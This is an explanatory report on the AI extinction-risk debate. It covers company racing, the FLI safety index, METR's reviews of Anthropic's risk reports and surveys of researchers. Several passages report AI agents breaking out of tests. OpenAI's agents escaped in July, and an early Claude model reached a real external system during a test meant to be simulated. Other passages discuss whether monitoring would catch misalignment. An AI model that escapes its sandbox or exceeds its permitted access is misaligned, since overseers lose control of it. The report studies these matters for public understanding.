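The demand for rules that bind everyone comes from a second account of the danger, which focuses more on competition between companies than on the machines. Axios described this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both be safer if both slowed down. If only one slows, it loses customers, investors and staff, and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up less safe. PauseAI calls this a race to the bottom and wants governments to act because it sees the race as a result of the market. Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, quoted in The Week's *Will AI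 end humanity?*, sees the same logic in individual developers, who persuade themselves to keep working because stopping would leave the field to less careful people. He calls the result a "one-way ratchet" towards greater risk.

Groups that believe the extinction argument see the race a little differently. ControlAI says the race assumes that some human can win it, when the winner would hand control to the AI. Anyone who fully accepted this would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, since there would be no prize to race for. The dilemma remains for people who think the danger is real but that they might come through it ahead of their rivals, or that someone else will build the system regardless. MIRI's campaign therefore largely tries to convince people that there is no prize. MIRI also doesn't expect the better-behaved companies to save anyone. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally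 be the most incompetent*, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, his book with Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even the more cautious companies are reckless.

The main evidence for the race is what people inside it say. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared it to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. The financial stakes are also evidence of a race. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, and companies and officials in the United States also worry about losing the lead to China. Even so, OpenAI paused training after the July incident, at what it called significant cost, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company can slow down alone for some weeks after a public embarrassment, but it is much less clear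 that one could do so for years.

### Concentrated power and present harm

The AI Now Institute sees danger in who owns AI and what they do with it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write in *Artificial Power* that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us". An employer or a welfare office, for example, may use AI to make decisions about people who had no say in the matter. The report's executive summary argues that the public can't hold the industry to account without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which are reshaping markets and public institutions as well as selling products. The institute draws its evidence from AI already used in workplaces, government, social services and infrastructure, where it finds that AI often increases inequality.

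The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI, national competition and unstoppable innovation helps to hide the harms AI has already caused and the market power behind them. Its claims are easier to check than claims about superintelligence because they concern things that have happened, but they are also less closely connected to the pace of AI progress. An unfair benefits system would still be unfair if companies trained no new models for a year, and a pause might even preserve the lead of the firms that are already ahead.

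Fight for the Future worries about both the harm AI has already done and the harm to come. Its statement *Don't trust the AI bros* (14 September 2026) came out in the week when heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that people shouldn't trust the executives but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", whether people use it to kill one another or swarms of agents do the damage. She asked for strict regulation that deals with both kinds of harm, and wanted legislators to take advice from independent experts and the communities most affected. She said the rules must not undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and run, or entrench the largest companies.

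### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The fourth account is about what people would lose even if nobody died. Its main text is Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition completed at a meeting in New Orleans in January and published in March. The preamble describes a "race to replace", in which AI takes over first as creator, counsellor, caregiver and companion, and then in most jobs and decisions. The 33 principles that follow come under five headings:

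- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentration of power
- protecting the human experience
- human agency and liberty
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies

Some of the proposals are familiar from the extinction debate, including a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Others have little to do with extinction, such as the proposals that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, that companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, that AI systems must not become legal persons, and that they should strengthen their users' abilities rather than let them wither.

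The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is its most unusual feature. The declaration's website shows the logos of 42 organisations, including ControlAI, PauseAI, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American trade union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. MIRI, the AI Now Institute and Fight for the Future are not among them. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, and include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

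The declaration has a broad range of signatories, but they endorse only the "spirit" of its principles, so a union that signed out of concern for jobs has not necessarily committed itself to a ban on superintelligence. The declaration lists principles and offers no evidence. When it was released, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that companies had already deployed systems that harmed children, and predicted that they would eliminate jobs and concentrate power in the hands of a few billionaires.

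Campaigners have a tactical reason to talk about children and jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the declaration. The study aimed to find messages that mobilise people, so its results don't show which messages describe the danger most accurately.

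### Where the demands part

If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly, most of MIRI's case against building one would no longer apply, but the AI Now Institute would have more to worry about than ever, since one firm would hold all that power.

The groups currently disagree about open models, which anyone can download. Fight for the Future wants to protect them. MIRI wants governments to track AI chips and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, which would leave little room for open models at the frontier. The groups also disagree, along different lines, about chatbots that pose as a child's best friend. The declaration's signatories would require safety tests before such a chatbot is released, as for a drug. The extinction argument gives no reason to oppose one, and PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal.

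The declaration and MIRI use "off-switch" to mean different things. The declaration means a mechanism that lets operators shut down a particular system, while MIRI means a set of institutions that could shut down frontier development altogether, with a chain of command and a record of where the hardware is. Many of the groups' legal demands, such as liability for developers, would not limit the pace of progress.

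### Objections and replies

PauseAI disputes the suspicion that the warnings are advertising by pointing to their timing. Researchers and activists with nothing to sell had been warning about extinction since the early 2000s, and the companies joined in only in 2023. Altman had written about the danger in 2015, but when he was asked about it at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. PauseAI also asks why OpenAI would promise a fifth of its compute to safety research if it didn't believe in the risk. This argument is weak because, as MIRI points out, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for superintelligence ten months after announcing it.

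Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler reply in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an executive's motives affect how far people should trust the executive, but have no bearing on how a superintelligence would behave. This is logically right, but most people can't examine the machines and have to rely on what companies tell them, so motives do affect how much weight a company's warning deserves. The July incident is better evidence than a warning, because the victim reported the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Greer's suspicion is also harder to dismiss than the one about advertising, since executives who persuade legislators that AI is terrifying may then get to help write the rules.

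The Washington Post took a different view in a September 2026 editorial quoted in The Week. It argued that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and cannot say how society will adapt. It feared that their warnings would push Congress into overregulating a promising technology. Jeff Bezos, who owns the newspaper, co-founded an AI company in 2025. Neither his interest in AI nor that of the executives settles the question.

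The editorial is partly right. Insiders know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but the extinction argument is about later systems, so an employee's reasoning about it has to be judged on its merits like anyone else's. But people who predict that all will be well don't know what those systems will be like either. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that many of the reassurances he has heard are intuitions without a chain of reasoning behind them, and that uncertainty about an extreme risk is a reason for precaution. That answers the Post's complaint about knowledge but not its worry about the downsides of precaution, which can also mean going without useful technology.

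Thomas Claburn of The Register, also quoted in The Week, finds the warnings unpersuasive because a takeover by machines would require "monumental human stupidity". But OpenAI's failures in July suggest that the ordinary mistakes of a large organisation would be enough. Nobody had switched on a monitor, and an early warning didn't reach the right people. Claburn would jail executives when their models do harm, and the declaration also asks for criminal penalties in some cases.

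The oldest complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes the editors of Nature, who in 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised that year's statement on extinction, said society had to deal with both.

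Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

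As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

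| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much they would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
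| How much they would matter | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. It is the largest number in the table but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the data don't fully support the paper's title. The third study was larger and did not reproduce the decrease. In every group in that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

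Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading five headlines. Their samples came from a paid survey platform and were balanced by ideology and gender, but did not represent the whole population. The critics also worry about legislators' time, research money and newspaper space, which are limited. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for benefits systems.

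## How do watchdogs judge whether AI companies are acting safely?

Watchdogs can study what an AI company publishes or persuade the company to give them inside access. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works mostly from documents and gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. METR has examined companies from the inside, Anthropic most thoroughly.

### How documents become a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies. FLI chose them mainly for how capable their models were in April 2026, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific practices or outcomes, in six domains:

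- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as whether outside experts test a model before release
- current harms (9), including scores on safety benchmarks and the handling of serious incidents
- safety frameworks (4), the published rules for what a company will do as its models become more dangerous
- existential safety (4), chiefly plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability (4), such as protection for whistleblowers
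- information sharing (10), which includes openness about incidents and the company's stance on regulation

According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

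Each reviewer reads the evidence for a whole domain, judges which indicators matter most without using a formula, and gives each company one letter grade for that domain. The letters are then converted to numbers, with A counting as 4.0, B as 3.0, C as 2.0, D as 1.0 and F as zero, and a plus or minus changing the value by about 0.3. If three reviewers gave a company C, C+ and B- for governance, its score would be the average of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.7, or 2.33. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The published letters appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ although it is closer to the 2.7 for a B-.

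| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

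The index's written findings don't always match its scorecard. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, and another gives the highest existential safety grade as a C-, though the highest on the scorecard in that domain is a D+. Reviewers wrote that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for very advanced AI, and that these companies scored above the others in this domain only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. Because every domain counts equally, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety in the overall grade. For a reader concerned mainly about loss of control, the last column is more useful than the overall grade.

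Four companies did worse than in the winter edition and only Meta did better. Some of these changes mean little, such as OpenAI's slip from C+ to C by 0.02 points. Scores may also have shifted because FLI added a reviewer and two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use. But xAI and DeepSeek fell too far for rounding to explain. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

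### Pledges that now depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards and committed the company to hold a model back if the safeguards weren't ready. Other companies wrote similar frameworks. All of these policies were voluntary, but they gave outsiders written commitments to hold the companies to.

The panel found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

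Anthropic had loosened a smaller promise before. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would call for them, before training any model that needed the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but without defining those warning signs in detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

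Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the newer policy as necessary flexibility. In a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that a company does far more to raise the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. He also points to costly choices Anthropic made voluntarily, such as having Mythos-class models in February 2026 but not selling them generally until June. OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in is similar evidence that companies sometimes stop without a binding pledge.

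If safety pledges let each company relax its rules when competitors don't apply similar ones, each can point to the others and none has to stop. The panel thought this encouraged a race to the bottom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the new version contains soft commitments and aspirations but no hard commitments. The finding that the pledges changed is about as solid as anything in the index, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It is harder to know whether companies would have kept the old promises, since none had yet faced a situation in which keeping one meant losing its lead.

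### What the documents leave out

Companies decide what to publish about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that does a lot but doesn't write about it, and that it has to assume official statements are true. Companies publish almost nothing about some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about a separate 2025 grading by the French nonprofit SaferAI, saying it didn't count all of the company's safety work.

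A company may also not know what has happened on its own computers. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a hacking test that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic didn't notice, so it could not have reported the case in response to a survey in April. After the OpenAI incident in July, it searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three other break-ins, but still missed this one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

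OpenAI's result also shows the limits of these grades. The company had the best grade for risk assessment because of its broad testing and use of outside testers, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the same month that FLI published the grade. The panel had, however, criticised the whole industry for paying too little attention to models that companies use internally before release, and had noted that OpenAI finished some outside testing only after a period of wide internal use.

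### Does FLI's campaigning affect the grades?

The influence of FLI's campaign is clearest in the information-sharing domain, where one indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether it answered FLI's survey. While it is defensible for an index about openness to reward a company for answering questions, it is much harder to justify rewarding agreement with the grader's policy, since a company could have careful safety practices and still oppose a ban.

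The endorsement probably has little effect on the final grade. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, so moving from an F to an A on the endorsement would add about 0.07 points. But that is more than the 0.04 by which Anthropic missed a B-, or the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+. Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the statement according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight they gave the endorsement.

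The panel's views matter more, because FLI asks reviewers to grade against an absolute standard, and what counts as adequate depends on how dangerous a reviewer thinks the technology is. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers, including Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are prominent voices of alarm about advanced AI. Every company fails the standard Russell set in the winter edition's press release, where he asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million, the level he said nuclear reactors have to meet.

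A severe standard lowers every company's grade, so the comparison between companies is more reliable than the grades themselves, though the standard could still favour some companies over others. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, because the businesses that download them add their own safety controls. This is partly fair, but Mistral also had no published safety framework, and a company with open models can still write one. SaferAI's findings in 2025 were broadly similar to FLI's, but they provide only limited corroboration because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains.

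### Inspection from within: METR and Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists on ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

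In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret and that the misbehaviour it already knows about would cause little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of its behaviour. If some misalignment has been missed, Anthropic argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. It also lists ways this reasoning could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

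Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any passage, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method but kept all its conclusions.

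The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or its success at alignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

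These judgements are compatible. A reviewer can believe a model is safe because its abilities are limited, and still think the checks are too crude to find a problem. But that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and METR's own work found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

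Reviews like this can change what a company tells the public. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to the public report, and METR published one version of its review that took them into account and one that didn't.

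METR had far more access when it looked at the automation of research again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic withheld from the public some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. It had cut nothing in October, when the reviewers had seen little. Better access gives the evaluator a sounder opinion, but everyone else has to rely more on trusting the evaluator.

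### Who can refuse an inspector?

In October 2026, as part of its plan for slowing AI progress, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk team has. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. METR's review that month, which it had begun under older terms, did not meet the requirements for access and freedom to publish.

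Anthropic's new terms for METR are better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can still demand cuts in narrowly defined categories, but METR may say publicly that a cut was unjustified, without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

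Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the paperwork.

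The bigger difference between bank examiners and METR is legal. American law lets a federal examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank can't choose its examiner or turn one away, and a senior examiner who leaves the job generally can't work for that bank for a year. Anthropic's job offer to a METR researcher broke no such rule. Who funds a watchdog matters less than whether the company can refuse it access. The regulator of America's national banks is funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises. METR takes no money from AI companies but, as Mother Jones stressed, has access only at their discretion.

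METR publishes its reports, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. But bank regulators can order a bank to fix inadequate controls, whereas METR could only tell the public when it found Anthropic's risk report inadequate.

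## How far do AI researchers share the concern?

Most published AI researchers think advanced AI will probably turn out well. About half also put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more, and they are split over whether progress should slow down. Some researchers at frontier AI companies are far more alarmed, while a few of the field's best-known scientists think the danger is close to zero.

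### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish AI papers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of the October 2023 round two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All 2,778 respondents had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. Some estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than extinction, since people could survive but permanently lose control of their future. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

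Respondents also estimated the probability of outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier. Campaigners who still use 14%, the figure in PauseAI's test-flight comparison, are quoting the earlier survey.

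AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the group invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 replies. On the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The rise in the median probably reflects a small shift in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, and about 47% of respondents had already said 10% or more in 2023, so a few more such answers were enough to move the median. Across all three versions of the question in the new round, 51% said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25%.

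Researchers who accept the risk don't necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. In 2023, 39% chose faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. A year later, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower, and support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

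A newer poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, found more caution among 103 researchers questioned online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace, according to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took this to mean that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. That may be so, but even a random sample of 103 people could easily miss the true figure by ten percentage points, and Cybernews asked its questions within weeks of calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. It also asked what should happen to frontier AI, whereas AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic about progress in general.

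Almost two thirds of the same researchers found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. When asked for the biggest danger of the next decade, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

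AI leaders also put misuse first in private conversation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). When its reporters asked which risk worried them most, almost all described a deadly engineered pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. Researchers rarely named extinction when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers were very different from the public warnings about extinction. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk.

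These results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 43% to 46% for scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. A campaigner can truthfully quote the 10% and a sceptic the 3%, since the 10% measures how likely researchers think a disaster is and the 3% measures what they worry about.

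### Why the numbers differ

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose five researchers put the chance of disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the 63% answer pulls the mean up to 16.2%. The 2023 survey had the same median and mean. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are.

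The choice of respondents matters more. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and said most of the risk was of disempowerment. People who expect AI to be safe rarely make a career of AI safety or get invited to such a meeting, so the survey shows how worried the leaders of one movement are.

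Audience members at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave even higher estimates, with a median between 40% and 60% before the discussion began. Estimates from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead, were at the low end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and then tried to persuade one another. The table compares the groups.

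| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 10% |
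| AI-safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard event | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 40–60% |

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 51% of those put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone else would have put it below 10%, the share among all invited researchers would be about 5%. If everyone else would have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics they could look up, such as seniority, but it doesn't show whether the researchers who didn't reply were more or less worried than those who did.

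Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned alarmist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The specialists in the 2022 tournament were unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the specialists dropped out before the end.

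Wording can change the answers even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of its question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Any disaster that fits this version also fits the broader one, so the narrower probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain some of the difference. Naming a specific cause probably also made the disaster easier to imagine.

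The largest effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Another group answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

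The public can't have held both views, and many people probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one. A percentage scale encourages answers between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2%. The phrase "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries. The institute changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change had the larger effect.

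An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that asking for odds would probably affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller than 750,000-fold and still be huge. If asking for odds lowered experts' answers only a thousandfold, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

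We can therefore learn little from the size of any one estimate. Comparisons are more reliable when the same people repeat their own questions, as AI Impacts does, or when different groups answer identical questions, as in the tournament. The tournament's specialists gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, and wording can't explain that difference.

### Why researchers disagree

More discussion doesn't seem to bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that tournament participants had four months and financial incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The most and least worried forecasters largely agreed about 45 shorter-term developments, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow from them.

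*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' differing risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

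Respondents who knew least about AI-safety research were the least worried. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This is the idea behind MIRI's premise that gaining resources is useful for almost any goal. Field concludes that many experts dismiss the danger without knowing the case for it.

Field's data can't establish that reading about AI safety makes researchers worry, because those who already worry may be more likely to read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that had trained them in the subject. They also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that the most frightened people understand the technology least. Field's result does show that a researcher's low estimate of the risk may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments,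 and shouldn't automatically count as a considered rejection of them.

Some sceptics know the arguments very well. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who are far more worried. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero and has said that an asteroid is more likely than AI to end humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, considers extinction pretty unlikely but puts the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of COVID-19 fairly high.

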